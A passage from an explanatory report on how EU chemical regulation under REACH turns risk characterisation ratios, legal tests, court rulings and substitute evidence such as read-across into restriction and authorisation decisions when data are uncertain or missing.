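# From risk characterisation to regulatory decision when evidence is uncertain or standard data are missing

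## What a risk characterisation says and what a regulator must decide

Chemical risk assessment is the practice of estimating whether a substance harms people or the environment under the conditions in which they are exposed to it. Public authorities rely on it when they decide whether to permit a pesticide, limit a solvent in paint or ban a flame retardant. The assessment ends with a risk characterisation, a statement that combines what toxicologists know about the substance's effects and about exposure to it. To make a decision, an authority must also know what each available measure would prevent and what it would cost, and must choose between acting now and waiting for better data. Authorities must often decide when nobody has good data on how harm grows with dose or on how much of the substance people take in.

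In the European Union, much of this work happens under REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), a 2006 regulation. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) administers it. The ideas behind the assessment are older and come from the United States.

### Four steps, and a line between assessment and policy

During the 1970s American federal agencies set up programmes to control substances that might cause cancer or other chronic disease, and their handling of saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde caused bitter disputes. Congress asked for a study of whether it would help to separate the people who estimate risks from the people who make policy. The outcome was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), in which a committee divided risk assessment into four steps:

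- **Hazard identification** establishes whether the substance causes a given effect at all. Hazard is the capacity to cause harm, whether or not anyone comes into contact with the substance: caustic soda in a sealed drum is a hazard.
- **Dose-response assessment** establishes how the probability of the effect changes with the size of the dose.
- **Exposure assessment** establishes how much of the substance reaches people, for how long and by which route, before or after controls.
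- **Risk characterisation** combines the dose-response relationship with the exposure, and describes the risk and the uncertainty around it.

The committee kept all four separate from risk management, which it defined as weighing the possible measures and choosing one in the light of engineering, economic, social and political concerns. It acknowledged that the two overlap. Assessors constantly meet gaps that the data cannot close, such as what a tumour in a mouse implies for a person, and how they bridge those gaps is partly a policy choice. The National Research Council therefore recommended written guidelines that fix these choices in advance, so that an agency does not have to argue the same general question again for every substance. The default numbers that ECHA uses today are choices of this kind.

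### From a rat study to a ratio

A company that makes or imports ten tonnes or more of a substance a year must carry out a chemical safety assessment under REACH. Annex I of the regulation, *General Provisions for Assessing Substances and Preparing Chemical Safety Reports*, sets out the rules. For human health, the company derives a DNEL, or derived no-effect level, which is the exposure people should not exceed. For the environment, it derives a PNEC, or predicted no-effect concentration, below which it expects no adverse effects in, say, river water or soil. Assessors usually calculate both by dividing a test result by assessment factors, which allow for differences between the test and the real situation.

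In an invented example, toxicologists give a substance to rats for 90 days, and the highest dose at which they find no adverse effect is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. This dose is called the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). ECHA's (2010) guidance on dose-response assessment for human health lists default factors for deriving a DNEL from such a result, and four of them are relevant here.

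The first is 4, for the difference in size and metabolism between rats and people. It rests on the assumption that equally toxic doses scale with body weight to the power of 0.75, so that the correction for a 70-kilogram person and a 250-gram rat is (70 / 0.25)^0.25, or about 4. (For a mouse it is 7, for a dog 1.4.) A further 2.5 covers whatever else makes people more sensitive than rats. Differences among people add a factor of 10 for the general population; for workers it is 5, because a workforce does not include the very young, the very old and the very ill. Finally, a factor of 2 allows for the step from a 90-day study to long-term exposure. The factors multiply:

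4 × 2.5 × 10 × 2 = 200

DNEL = 50 / 200 = 0.25 mg/kg a day

The company then divides the exposure by the DNEL to get the risk characterisation ratio, or RCR. For the environment, it divides the predicted concentration by the PNEC. If people take in 0.1 mg/kg a day, the RCR is 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4. If they take in 0.5 mg/kg a day, it is 2. Under ECHA's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment* (2016), an RCR below 1 counts as adequate control of the risk and an RCR above 1 does not. A company that arrives at 2 refines its data or adds protective measures, then recalculates until the ratio falls below 1 or the company concludes that it cannot show control. Every RCR, for every route, population and effect, has to be below 1, and the data behind them have to be robust.

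ECHA prefers factors based on data about the substance itself and treats the defaults as a fallback. Such data are scarce, however, and assessors use the defaults even for well-studied chemicals. ECHA's *Reference DNELs derived for DEHP*, for example, starts from a three-generation rat study of this plastic softener, with a NOAEL of 4.8 mg/kg a day, and applies the default factors of 4 and 2.5, with a further factor of 5 for workers and 10 for everyone else.

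Because the factors multiply, the RCR depends heavily on which study is available. In the table, the invented substance and its NOAEL of 50 stay the same, and only the study length or the population changes. The default factor for extrapolating from a 28-day study to long-term exposure is 6. A chronic study, which lasts one and a half to two years in rodents, needs no such factor.

| Study | Population | Overall factor | DNEL (mg/kg a day) | RCR at 0.1 | RCR at 0.5 |
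|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | General | 600 | 0.083 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 90 days | General | 200 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 90 days | Workers | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chronic | General | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

An exposure of 0.1 passes with the 90-day study and fails with the 28-day study, although the substance, the people and their intake are the same. That is reasonable if the purpose is caution, since a short study can miss damage that develops slowly. But a high RCR can therefore result from a dangerous exposure or from limited data, and a regulator cannot tell which from the number alone.

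### Effects with and without a threshold

For most toxic effects, toxicologists assume a threshold dose below which the body breaks the substance down or repairs the damage, and no illness follows. The DNEL depends on this assumption. Substances that damage DNA directly are the usual exception. A single altered cell can in principle grow into a tumour, so any additional dose slightly raises the chance of cancer. Nobody can set a safe level for these non-threshold substances, so they have no DNEL.

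What ECHA offers instead is the DMEL, the derived minimal effect level, an exposure at which the remaining risk is of very low concern. One way of deriving it is to draw a straight line from the tumour rate in the test animals down to zero dose, and to read off the dose that corresponds to a chosen lifetime risk. No EU law fixes that risk. As indicative values ECHA gives 1 in 100,000 for workers and 1 in 1,000,000 for the general population. If ten million people live with exposure at the second level, the line implies ten cancers over their lifetimes, and double the exposure implies twenty. So there is an odd reversal. For a substance with no safe level the assessor can put a number on expected cases, however rough, while for a threshold effect the standard method yields no such number. (The other route to a DMEL, which divides the test result by one large assessment factor, yields none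 either.)

It is hard to know how far to trust the straight line, because no feasible experiment can check it. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the opening chapter of the National Academies' 1983 report, reports that the largest animal study then on record used 24,000 animals and could still measure only the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%. Regulators often worry about smaller risks, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Several curves fit the same animal data about equally well but diverge, sometimes widely, at the doses people receive. Thresholds are no easier to observe. Bladder tumours in that large study seemed to show one, until analysts replotted the data on a finer scale and found that tumours increased with dose even at the lowest doses tested.

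The threshold assumption has also been challenged for effects other than cancer. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), a later committee of the National Academies argued that such effects do not necessarily have a threshold in a whole population. People already have other exposures and illnesses, so a small extra dose may be enough to make some of them ill. If the committee was right, some exposures with an RCR below 1 still make a few people ill. ECHA's defaults do not rule this out, since ECHA accepts that a factor of 10 protects "the larger part of the population" and that always protecting the most sensitive person would require an unworkably large factor.

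### Why an RCR of 2 is not twice the risk

For a threshold effect, an RCR of 2 means that the margin between people's exposure and the dose that caused no visible harm in animals is half what the assessors wanted. In the invented case, people take in 0.5 mg/kg a day, which is one hundredth of the dose that caused no visible harm in the rats. The DNEL is one two-hundredth of that dose. An RCR of 2 doesn't mean that the risk is double that at an RCR of 1, and it doesn't predict how many people will fall ill. Whether anyone falls ill at a margin of 100 depends on where the threshold lies in people and how steeply harm rises above it, and the rat study measured neither.

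Suppose two substances both have an RCR of 2, and a million people take in 0.5 mg/kg a day of each. With the first, even the most sensitive people fall ill only above 5 mg/kg, so there are no cases. With the second, the most sensitive people react from 0.3 mg/kg upwards, and one person in a thousand is ill at 0.5 mg/kg, which makes 1,000 cases. A rule that halves exposure lowers the RCR from 2 to 1 for both substances, but it prevents 1,000 illnesses with the second and none with the first. An authority that had only the RCRs could not see this difference, which is most of what it needs to know.

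The ratio also leaves out other facts that matter to a decision. It does not include the number of people exposed or, as a rule, how often they are exposed. ECHA tells assessors to use the dose on the days when exposure happens and not to average it over the year, so a task done ten times a year can have the same RCR as a daily one. Severity affects the ratio only in exceptional cases, through a larger factor, so an increase in liver weight and a birth defect can have identical ratios.

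In the National Academies' chapter, the 1983 committee defined risk characterisation as estimating the incidence of a health effect under given conditions of exposure, or how many people get ill. An RCR is a risk characterisation under REACH but not under that definition. The toxicologist Weihsueh Chiu of Texas A&M University similarly writes that most chemical risk assessments "are actually 'safety assessments'" (Chiu, 2020). They aim to assure people that a risk is absent, whereas an analysis of benefits needs the expected change in the number of cases under each policy option.

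*Chemical Risk Assessment and Translation to Socio-Economic Assessments*, Chiu's (2016) slides for an OECD workshop, compares two real assessments. When American officials reviewed the air quality standard for lead, then 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre, their analysts estimated how many IQ points children would gain in total under six stricter standards. The estimated gain was 230,000 points at either 0.5 or 0.4, 360,000 at 0.2 and 510,000 at 0.1. Officials could therefore see that tightening the standard from 0.2 to 0.1 would add an estimated 150,000 points, while tightening it from 0.5 to 0.4 would add no estimated gain. EU assessors of the flame retardant HBCD started from a dose of 22.9 mg/kg a day, linked to a 5% increase in liver weight, and checked whether the margin between that dose and human exposure was large enough. On risk reduction, they could conclude only that further measures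 were necessary or that they were not. They did not estimate how much illness any particular measure would prevent, and a slightly heavier liver is hard to express as an illness that people would pay to avoid.

Comparing HBCD with lead is a little unfair, because lead has been studied in children for decades and few other substances have. The US Environmental Protection Agency, in its account of the 1983 model, notes that fairly complete dose-response relationships exist for some common air pollutants, such as ozone and carbon monoxide, but that the data for toxic air pollutants in general come mostly from exposures well above those in the environment. An assessor can still produce an RCR from one animal study and a list of default factors, which is an advantage. If every ratio is far below 1, the regulator may have little left to decide. The decision is harder when a ratio is above 1 and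 the remedy is expensive. The National Academies committee wrote that the reference dose, the American counterpart of the DNEL, draws "a bright line between possible harm and safety" and is of limited use for comparing risks with benefits. The committee kept the four steps but wanted assessors to start from the regulator's options and estimate the risk under each.

The same gap between test result and decision arises for AI systems. A test can measure what a system is able to do, such as help with steps towards a biological weapon, but the score does not show how many people would attempt harm with the system or how much further they would get by using it. Whoever decides on the system's release has to use other evidence to estimate that harm and how much of it each restriction would prevent.

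### Who does what under REACH

Companies supply most of the data. Manufacturers and importers register their substances with ECHA, assess them and calculate the RCRs. A company that wants to keep using a listed substance of very high concern applies for an authorisation, a time-limited permission for a particular use. Member state authorities examine selected substances in more depth, enforce the rules on their own territory and can propose a restriction, which is an EU-wide limit or ban. ECHA checks registrations, publishes the guidance and prepares restriction proposals when the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks for them.

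Two expert committees at ECHA then give opinions on restriction proposals and applications for authorisation. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) assesses the hazard, the exposure, and whether the proposed measures or conditions would deal with the risk. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) assesses what society would gain and lose. The shortcomings of the RCR matter most for SEAC, because its members must weigh avoided harm against costs, and a ratio of 2 does not measure how much harm would be avoided.

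The Commission drafts the restriction or authorisation decision, and the REACH Committee, made up of member state representatives, votes on the draft, so neither of the committees that give opinions makes the decision. The European Parliament and the Council can object to a restriction after that vote. Public authorities must justify a restriction, whereas a company must justify its own authorisation.

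## The legal tests for restricting or authorising a chemical

How much evidence is needed depends on what the law requires to be shown and who has to show it. Most chemicals may stay on the EU market until public authorities make the case for a restriction. But companies must stop using a substance on the authorisation list by a fixed date unless they obtain permission. Lacking the same measurement can therefore mean that one substance stays in use and another, at least on paper, comes off the market.

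### Restriction: from dossier to vote

Article 68 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), the legal text of REACH, sets two conditions for a restriction. The substance must pose an unacceptable risk to human health or the environment, and the risk must need action across the whole EU. The Commission must also consider the socio-economic impact, including whether alternatives exist. REACH does not define "unacceptable", and an RCR above 1 is not enough to show that a risk is unacceptable, because it does not estimate the harm. The Commission and the member states therefore have to judge each case. They need not wait for conclusive proof, because REACH rests on the precautionary principle.

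The procedure starts with a dossier, which a member state or ECHA has twelve months to write in line with Annex XV of the regulation. The dossier has to describe the hazard and the risk, give the available information on alternatives, and show that existing measures are not enough. It must also explain why a restriction is the most appropriate EU-wide measure. To qualify, the restriction has to target the exposures that cause the risk and reduce the risk to an acceptable level within a reasonable time, and it has to be proportionate to the size of the risk. Companies must be able to comply with it, and authorities must be able to enforce it and monitor the results. A socio-economic analysis is optional at this stage.

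RAC and SEAC check that the dossier is complete, and ECHA publishes it for six months of comments. RAC has nine months from publication to give its opinion on whether the restriction would reduce the risk. SEAC has twelve months to give its opinion on the socio-economic impact, and must first publish a draft for comment. If the Commission then finds that the conditions of Article 68 are met, it has three months to draft an amendment to Annex XVII, the list of restrictions. It must give detailed reasons if its draft departs from the original proposal or the committees' opinions. The REACH Committee then votes on the draft.

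If everyone met these deadlines, a draft would exist a little over two years after work on the dossier began. The full process often takes much longer. Carlos de Prada, a critic of the system who directs the Spanish campaign Hogar sin Tóxicos, says in El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026) that more than ten years can pass between the first signs that a substance is dangerous and a restriction. His figure includes the years before anyone proposes a measure. According to The Brussels Times' *EU to tighten restrictions on hundreds of hazardous chemicals under updated plan*, the EU has adopted eleven restrictions since 2022 and had six more in the final stages when the Commission updated its list. Work on others continues, including the proposal on PFAS, the persistent "forever chemicals".

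Article 68(2) lets the Commission propose a restriction without the usual dossier or committee opinions when a substance belongs to the most strongly classified groups of carcinogens, mutagens or reproductive toxicants and consumers could use it. The classification largely replaces an exposure estimate, making this a rare case in which REACH lets authorities act mainly on hazard.

### Authorisation: two routes to permission

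Authorisation applies to substances of very high concern that the Commission has placed on another list, Annex XIV. Each has a "sunset date", after which nobody may sell or use it without permission. A company that applies at least 18 months before that date may keep selling or using the substance until the Commission decides. For chromium trioxide, which is used in chrome plating, the application deadline was 21 March 2016 and the sunset date was 21 September 2017.

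Article 60 offers two routes to authorisation. Under the first, the Commission must grant the authorisation if the applicant's chemical safety report shows that the risk is adequately controlled, which mostly means an RCR below 1. This route is closed to non-threshold substances. It is also closed to substances that persist in the environment and build up in living things, because a PNEC is little assurance of safety when a chemical's concentration keeps rising.

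When the first route is not open, the Commission may grant an authorisation under the second only if the applicant shows both that the socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The Commission must refuse if there is a suitable alternative, however large the benefits. An alternative is suitable only if it would lower the overall risk and is technically and economically feasible. In its decision, the Commission must consider the risk that remains after protective measures, the benefits of the use, the consequences of a refusal and the applicant's analysis of alternatives.

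An applicant needs an estimate of the harm to show that benefits outweigh the risk, and an RCR does not provide one. For a non-threshold carcinogen, the straight-line method can provide this estimate, but only if the applicant knows the exposure.

The table shows what follows when a decisive piece of evidence is missing.

| Decision | Who must make the case | What they must show | If they cannot show it | Use in the meantime |
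|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction (Article 68) | Member state or ECHA, then the Commission | Unacceptable risk that needs EU-wide action | No restriction | Continues |
| Authorisation, adequate control (Article 60(2)) | Applicant | Exposure below the DNEL or PNEC | The applicant must rely on the second route | Continues if the applicant met the deadline |
| Authorisation, socio-economic route (Article 60(4)) | Applicant | Benefits outweigh the risk, and no suitable alternative | Refusal | Continues if the applicant met the deadline |

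The effects listed in the last column weaken the incentives listed in the others. A company gains no legal advantage from a gap in its own application, but if the gap delays the decision, the company can keep using the substance for longer.

### Where scientific advice ends

A dispute over the plastic softener DEHP showed how hard it can be to keep the committees' scientific advice separate from the political decision. In 2014 SEAC assessed an application to keep recycling plastic that contained DEHP. It concluded that authorising the use "would be proportional", and its general arguments included a political and societal incentive to promote recycling. In November 2015 the European Parliament passed a resolution opposing the draft authorisation and raised concerns that the committees were going beyond their scientific role into policy and doing the applicants' work for them.

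In a note to its management board, ECHA (2016) accepted part of the criticism. It agreed that neither committee should make policy judgements and that the remark about recycling could look inconsistent with a scientific role. It also regretted the word "proportional". In an authorisation, SEAC assesses the benefits and costs of granting or refusing permission and checks the applicant's analysis. Its standard conclusion is that it has no reservations that would change the validity of the applicant's claim that benefits outweigh the risk. ECHA rejected the second complaint, saying that the committees run their own calculations to verify an application but do not complete it for the company.

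For restrictions, SEAC does give a view on proportionality, in the narrow sense of whether the benefits justify the costs. ECHA cites the opinion on bisphenol A, in which SEAC thought the proposed restriction unlikely to be proportionate in this sense but noted that it might have favourable effects on distribution and affordability. SEAC left the Commission and the member states to decide the political question of whether such effects justify a restriction whose costs appear to exceed its benefits. The Commission restricted bisphenol A in thermal paper, which is used for till receipts, later in 2016.

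The division is sensible, but less clean than the note suggests. An official who reads that SEAC has no reservations about a company's favourable conclusion will understand much the same thing as from the word "proportional". The harder judgement in the DEHP case concerned missing data. RAC found that the exposure assessment for workers was not adequate for the broad range of uses in the application, and could not propose conditions specific enough to make up for it. It recommended a short review period, after which the company would have to justify the use again. SEAC had no quantitative estimate of the health impact, so it assessed the impact qualitatively. Both committees nevertheless confirmed that the application contained all the information the law required. The Court of Justice later ruled against the Commission on whether an application can be complete in form and still contain too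 little information about the risk.

### What the courts have made of unresolved doubt

The first of two important rulings concerned lead chromates, which are yellow and red pigments for paint. vLex's *Judgment of the Court of 25 February 2021, Commission v Sweden* (2021) recounts that the company DCC Maastricht applied in November 2013 for permission to sell two of them. The Commission granted it in 2016 on the socio-economic route, although other companies and several member states had said during the procedure that suitable alternatives were already available. The Commission tried to deal with this doubt by adding a condition that allowed the pigments only where users truly needed their performance. Sweden took the Commission to court.

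The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled the authorisation in March 2019. It held that the applicant has to prove that no suitable alternative exists, and bears the risk if this cannot be proved. The Commission had to examine the evidence from third parties and settle the question before granting the authorisation. One of the conditions left users to find out whether they needed the pigments, which suggested that the Commission had not finished its own assessment. The Commission appealed, but the European Court of Justice upheld the annulment in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2021). Under that ruling, the Commission may grant an authorisation only if the remaining uncertainty is negligible, though it does not need absolute certainty.

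The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019) describes the first ruling as good news for companies that develop safer products. This is fair, because if doubt about alternatives had counted in the applicant's favour, a firm that had invested in a substitute could have lost its market to a competitor that had failed to look for one.

The second case concerned the assessment of risk as well as alternatives. In 2015 Lanxess Deutschland, a German chemicals company, applied for authorisation of six uses of chromium trioxide, which causes cancer and damages genetic material. The application covered many sites further down the supply chain. The European Parliament objected to an authorisation in 2019, but the Commission granted one in December 2020, with some limits. Parliament sued, arguing that the Commission could not weigh benefits against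 a risk that nobody had properly assessed, and that the analysis of alternatives was inadequate.

In April 2023 the Court of Justice agreed on both points in case C-144/21. According to the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023), a report of the judgment, the Court accepted the Commission's point that every scientific assessment contains some uncertainty, but found that the Commission had not sufficiently checked whether the company had supplied the information that REACH requires. RAC had warned in its opinion that it could not assess the level of risk because the application had too many shortcomings. The Court annulled the authorisation for functional chrome plating, for surface treatment in aerospace and several other industries, and for the preparation of mixtures for these uses. It also held that the competitiveness of EU industry alone cannot justify a use that is not strictly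 necessary.

Together the rulings limit how the Commission can handle gaps in the data. It can accept minor uncertainty, but a review period or a monitoring requirement cannot replace evidence that the applicant should have supplied. On that reasoning, it would be hard today to defend RAC's answer in the DEHP case, which was a shorter authorisation because the exposure data were too thin.

The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) sets out what an applicant must now supply. The applicant must describe the use precisely enough for a meaningful search for alternatives, and "various items" is too vague. It must show why it needs each function of the substance and at what level of performance. Any claim that customers would reject a substitute needs solid evidence. Exposure data must represent every site in the application. If a company's application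 covers 40 factories and it has measurements from five, it can rely on those measurements only if it shows that working conditions and protective measures at the other 35 are sufficiently similar. An authority that wants to restrict the same use must instead persuade RAC that high readings at five factories point to a risk across the EU.

Parliament won its case because nobody had shown that the use of chromium trioxide was safe enough or necessary, but after the annulment the use continued with fewer legal safeguards than before. Had the annulment taken effect at once, the transitional rule for applications that await a decision would have let companies keep using the substance without the protective conditions in the authorisation. The Court therefore kept the old authorisation in force for a year, but the Commission did not take a new decision in that time. Since 20 April 2024, the companies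 covered by the application have been free to use the substance without those conditions, as the Commission confirmed a year later.

### Delay, and who benefits from it

REACH gives the Commission three months after the committees' opinions to draft an authorisation decision. The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU institutions but cannot impose a remedy. In her *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* of October 2024, the then Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found that the Commission took 14.5 months on average to prepare a draft, almost five times the limit. Only 38 procedures, or 20%, had ended within twelve months of the opinions, including the vote and final adoption. Another 151 had taken longer, some up to 54 months, and 31 had been open for more than 18 months.

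The Commission replied that three months was unrealistic for so many complex files. Two of its departments share responsibility and have to agree. ECHA first checks only that an application is complete, not whether its information is good, so the Commission sometimes had to go back to the applicant and then wait for RAC and SEAC to add to their opinions. Large batches of applications had arrived unexpectedly. The Commission had also put pending files on hold until the courts ruled on lead chromates and chromium trioxide, and Parliament's objections and long discussions among the member states took more time.

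The European Ombudsman was not persuaded by much of this and found maladministration. She reasoned that an institution cannot blame its own organisation for missing a legal deadline, and that court cases are part of its ordinary work. Her main argument was that the applicant bears the burden of proof, so serious uncertainty means it has not made its case, and the Commission should refuse the application rather than spend months trying to resolve the doubt. She asked the Commission to dismiss inadequate applications early, and suggested that RAC and SEAC could flag them. She also wanted fuller records of the REACH Committee's meetings, so that the public could see why a file was delayed.

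The legal reasoning is strong but hard to apply. The Ombudsman conceded that it is not easy to distinguish an application with too little information from a complete one that raises doubts later. A refusal can also force many companies to stop a process at short notice, which makes officials reluctant to refuse on the written documents alone. But use of the chemical may continue while the Commission deliberates, and after inspecting twelve files, the Ombudsman could not rule out that some companies submit applications with too little information for that reason.

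When the European Commission reviewed its pending applications in the light of the chromium trioxide ruling, it found twelve that did not comply, mostly because the companies had not justified the function and performance they needed. The Commission said it had asked these applicants for the missing information and planned to put the files to the REACH Committee after SEAC had assessed it. In a 2022 decision, however, the Commission had taken the view that accepting late information would be "an abuse of process", because the substance would stay on the market for longer or without conditions. There is still some case for a second chance if the companies applied before the Court had spelled out the standard.

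### Where the revision of REACH stands

Articles 60 and 68 of REACH, and the case law on them, still set these tests in December 2026, because the Commission did not go ahead with a revision that might have changed them. It announced the revision in its 2020 Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability and postponed it several times. In September 2025 its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments, gave a negative opinion. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue its proposal. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) lists changes to the authorisation procedure among the reforms that now appear to have been abandoned.

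Two other pieces of legislation are easy to confuse with the abandoned revision. Omnibus VI, which ministers have approved, changes the rules on labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers (The Brussels Times, *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*). The Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/… on the European Chemicals Agency* (2026) also amends parts of REACH.

The Commission can still change the annexes of REACH without new primary legislation, and doing so can alter a legal test without changing its wording. One possible change is to add a mixture assessment factor, to allow for people encountering many chemicals at once while REACH mostly assesses them singly. In its simplest form, assessors would divide the acceptable exposure by this additional factor. The invented substance of the previous section had an RCR of 0.4 at an exposure of 0.1 mg/kg a day.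 With a mixture factor of 5, also invented, the RCR would be 2, and the applicant would no longer have shown adequate control at that exposure. National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* reports that in August 2026 the Commission's environment department drew attention to research on a more refined version, which divides an acceptable total risk among substances according to their contribution. The Commission has not said whether it will propose a mixture assessment factor.

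## Estimating hazard and exposure when standard tests are missing

REACH lists the tests that a company must supply when it registers a substance, and the list grows with the annual quantity. From ten tonnes a year it normally includes a 28-day study in rodents, and from 100 tonnes it adds a 90-day study and a study of effects on unborn young. A company may replace many of these tests with other evidence, and the law allows tests on vertebrates only as a last resort. A regulator who needs a no-effect dose or an exposure figure therefore often has to assess substitute evidence instead of a direct measurement.

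### How often standard data are missing

The most systematic count of how often standard tests are missing comes from the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. In *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) examined 2,053 registration dossiers, submitted by March 2017, for substances that companies made or imported at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year. They checked eight properties, including toxicity after repeated doses, damage to genetic material, reproductive toxicity and ecotoxicity. They found an accepted standard study of the registered substance itself in only 12% of the entries. In 57%, the company relied on substitute data or gave a reason for leaving the test out.

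The team then drew 500 dossiers at random and checked whether the substitutes and the reasons met the formal requirements. On average, 45% of the entries complied, 24% did not, and the other 31% were inconclusive. For ecotoxicity, 46% failed. For reproductive toxicity, only 9% failed, but 76% were inconclusive, so the low failure rate does not show that the data are good.

Because the check assessed only form, an argument from a similar substance could count as compliant if the company had justified it and attached an acceptable study, even if a toxicologist would have rejected the reasoning. The 24% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many entries are inadequate. Some of the undecided entries, however, contained non-standard studies that may be sound.

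ECHA's figures are more recent, but they cannot show how common data gaps are in general because the agency concentrated on dossiers with potential gaps. According to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*, ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers in five years and issued 1,198 decisions requiring 6,693 further items of information, or between five and six per decision. For 2025, ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025* (2026) reports 214 compliance checks covering 196 substances and nearly 1,200 registrations. ECHA also looked at 13 dossiers from companies that had opted out of a joint submission with other registrants, and almost all failed. The German sample is older, but its 500 dossiers were drawn at random, so it remains the better guide to how often a regulator will meet a gap.

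Some substances have no dossier at all. In *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers, the presidency of the Council of the European Union cited 2,603 inspections in 29 countries. Inspectors found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration.

### Evidence from similar substances

The most common substitute is read-across, in which a company uses test data on one substance (the source) to predict a property of a similar one (the target). It accounted for about a third of the substitutes and waivers that Oertel and colleagues assessed. Read-across is attractive because it can give the same kind of result as the missing test. If a company has no 90-day study of its solvent but has one of a close chemical relative, it can calculate a DNEL from the relative's no-effect dose in the usual way.

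Annex XI of REACH, which sets the general rules for replacing standard tests, accepts read-across if the substances have similar structures and their properties are likely to be similar or to change in a regular pattern across a group. The similarity may come from a shared functional group, for example, or from common breakdown products. The source study must cover the main measurements of the missing test and last at least as long, and the company must document its reasoning.

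Read-across fails when a small difference in chemical structure causes a large difference in effects on the body. The solvent hexane damages nerves because the body converts it into 2,5-hexanedione. Pentane has one carbon atom fewer and heptane one more, but neither damages nerves to a comparable degree. An assessor who read across from pentane to hexane would miss the nerve damage, which is hexane's most important effect.

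Suppose the invented substance from the earlier sections has no 90-day study, but a related substance has a 90-day no-effect dose of 80 mg/kg a day. Dividing this by the overall factor of 200 gives a DNEL of 0.4, so an exposure of 0.1 has an RCR of 0.25. If the substance's own no-effect dose is actually 15, the DNEL should be 0.075 and the RCR 1.3. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and you can't tell from the ratio of 0.25 that it depends on a judgement about similarity.

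In the German check, 61% of the read-across arguments met the formal requirements, while 17% failed because the justification was missing or insufficient or the study of the source substance was inadequate. The rest mostly relied on studies that followed no standard guideline. When ECHA's evaluators examine a dossier, they also assess the scientific argument, using the agency's Read-Across Assessment Framework to score each element from 1 to 5, where 3 means just sufficient confidence.

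The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises on risks in food and feed, has published its own guidance on such arguments. *Guidance on the use of read-across for chemical safety assessment* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025) sets out seven steps, from framing the problem to reporting the conclusion. One step is devoted to assessing uncertainty, and the guidance provides a template for it. The assessor identifies what could be wrong with the choice of source substance, the data on it and the prediction, then judges the conclusion's overall uncertainty. If the uncertainty is too large for the purpose, the assessor looks for more data to reduce it, including results from non-animal methods. Farcal (2025), in *Guidance on the Use of Read-Across for Chemical Safety Assessment*, a presentation to EFSA's network on food contact materials, lists filling data gaps and keeping EFSA's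 panels consistent among the reasons for the guidance.

Such a template would also help a REACH regulator, although the guidance does not apply to REACH. The regulator could use a written list of doubts to see whether a prediction could be wrong by a factor of two or of fifty. How much doubt is tolerable depends on the decision. If the no-effect dose were overestimated tenfold, an RCR of 0.01 would rise to 0.1 and still pass, but an RCR of 0.25 would rise to 2.5 and fail.

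### Prediction from structure

A company can also use a computer model that predicts a property of a substance from its molecular structure. Toxicologists call this a (Q)SAR, a qualitative or quantitative structure-activity relationship. Its developers take a set of substances with known test results, describe each molecule by a few features, and fit a rule that links the features to the results.

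A simple and long-established example predicts how strongly a chemical builds up in fish. It needs only the log Kow, which measures how much more readily the substance dissolves in octanol, a fat-like solvent, than in water:

log BCF = 0.85 × log Kow − 0.70

The bioconcentration factor (BCF) is a chemical's concentration in fish divided by its concentration in the water. The equation gives a BCF of about 70 for a log Kow of 3 and about 500 for a log Kow of 4. The estimate takes seconds and doesn't require killing any fish.

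The equation works because many chemicals accumulate in fat. PFOS, one of the PFAS, instead binds to proteins in blood and liver, so its solubility in fat is a poor guide to how it accumulates. The equation also overestimates the build-up of substances that fish can break down quickly. Annex XI therefore allows a prediction to be used only if the substance lies within the model's applicability domain, the range of substances for which the model is known to work. It also requires that the model's scientific validity be established, that the result be adequate for classifying the substance or assessing its risk, and that the company document the method.

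Models best predict properties that depend on a few physical or chemical features. They predict toxicity after months of exposure much less well, because it involves many organs and mechanisms. Many models also give only a yes-or-no result, such as whether a substance causes mutations in bacteria. This result can help identify a hazard, but an assessor cannot calculate a DNEL from it.

### Several weak sources together

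When no single source is good enough, a company can combine several in a weight-of-evidence argument. It might argue that an old study with too few animals, read-across from a similar substance and a computer prediction all lead to the same conclusion. Annex XI allows this if independent sources together support a conclusion that none could support alone.

Agreement between sources is much stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each of three sources has a 1 in 5 chance of wrongly showing no effect. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 125. But if all three rely on the same study, that chance may still be 1 in 5, and adding more sources based on that study may not reduce it.

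Weight-of-evidence arguments did worse than read-across in the German check. Only 28% met the formal requirements and 24% did not. Oertel and colleagues could not decide on the other 48%, because those arguments used only non-standard studies or their results contradicted one another. The arguments that failed often included a read-across or a computer prediction that the company had not documented properly, and the additional sources did not make up for this.

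### Cell tests and other non-animal methods

New approach methodologies (NAMs) supply safety information without a standard animal test. The term usually covers cell-based and chemical tests, computer models and read-across. REACH now normally requires non-animal tests as the standard for skin irritation, eye irritation and skin allergy, where the damage begins at the point of contact and toxicologists understand the steps that lead to it.

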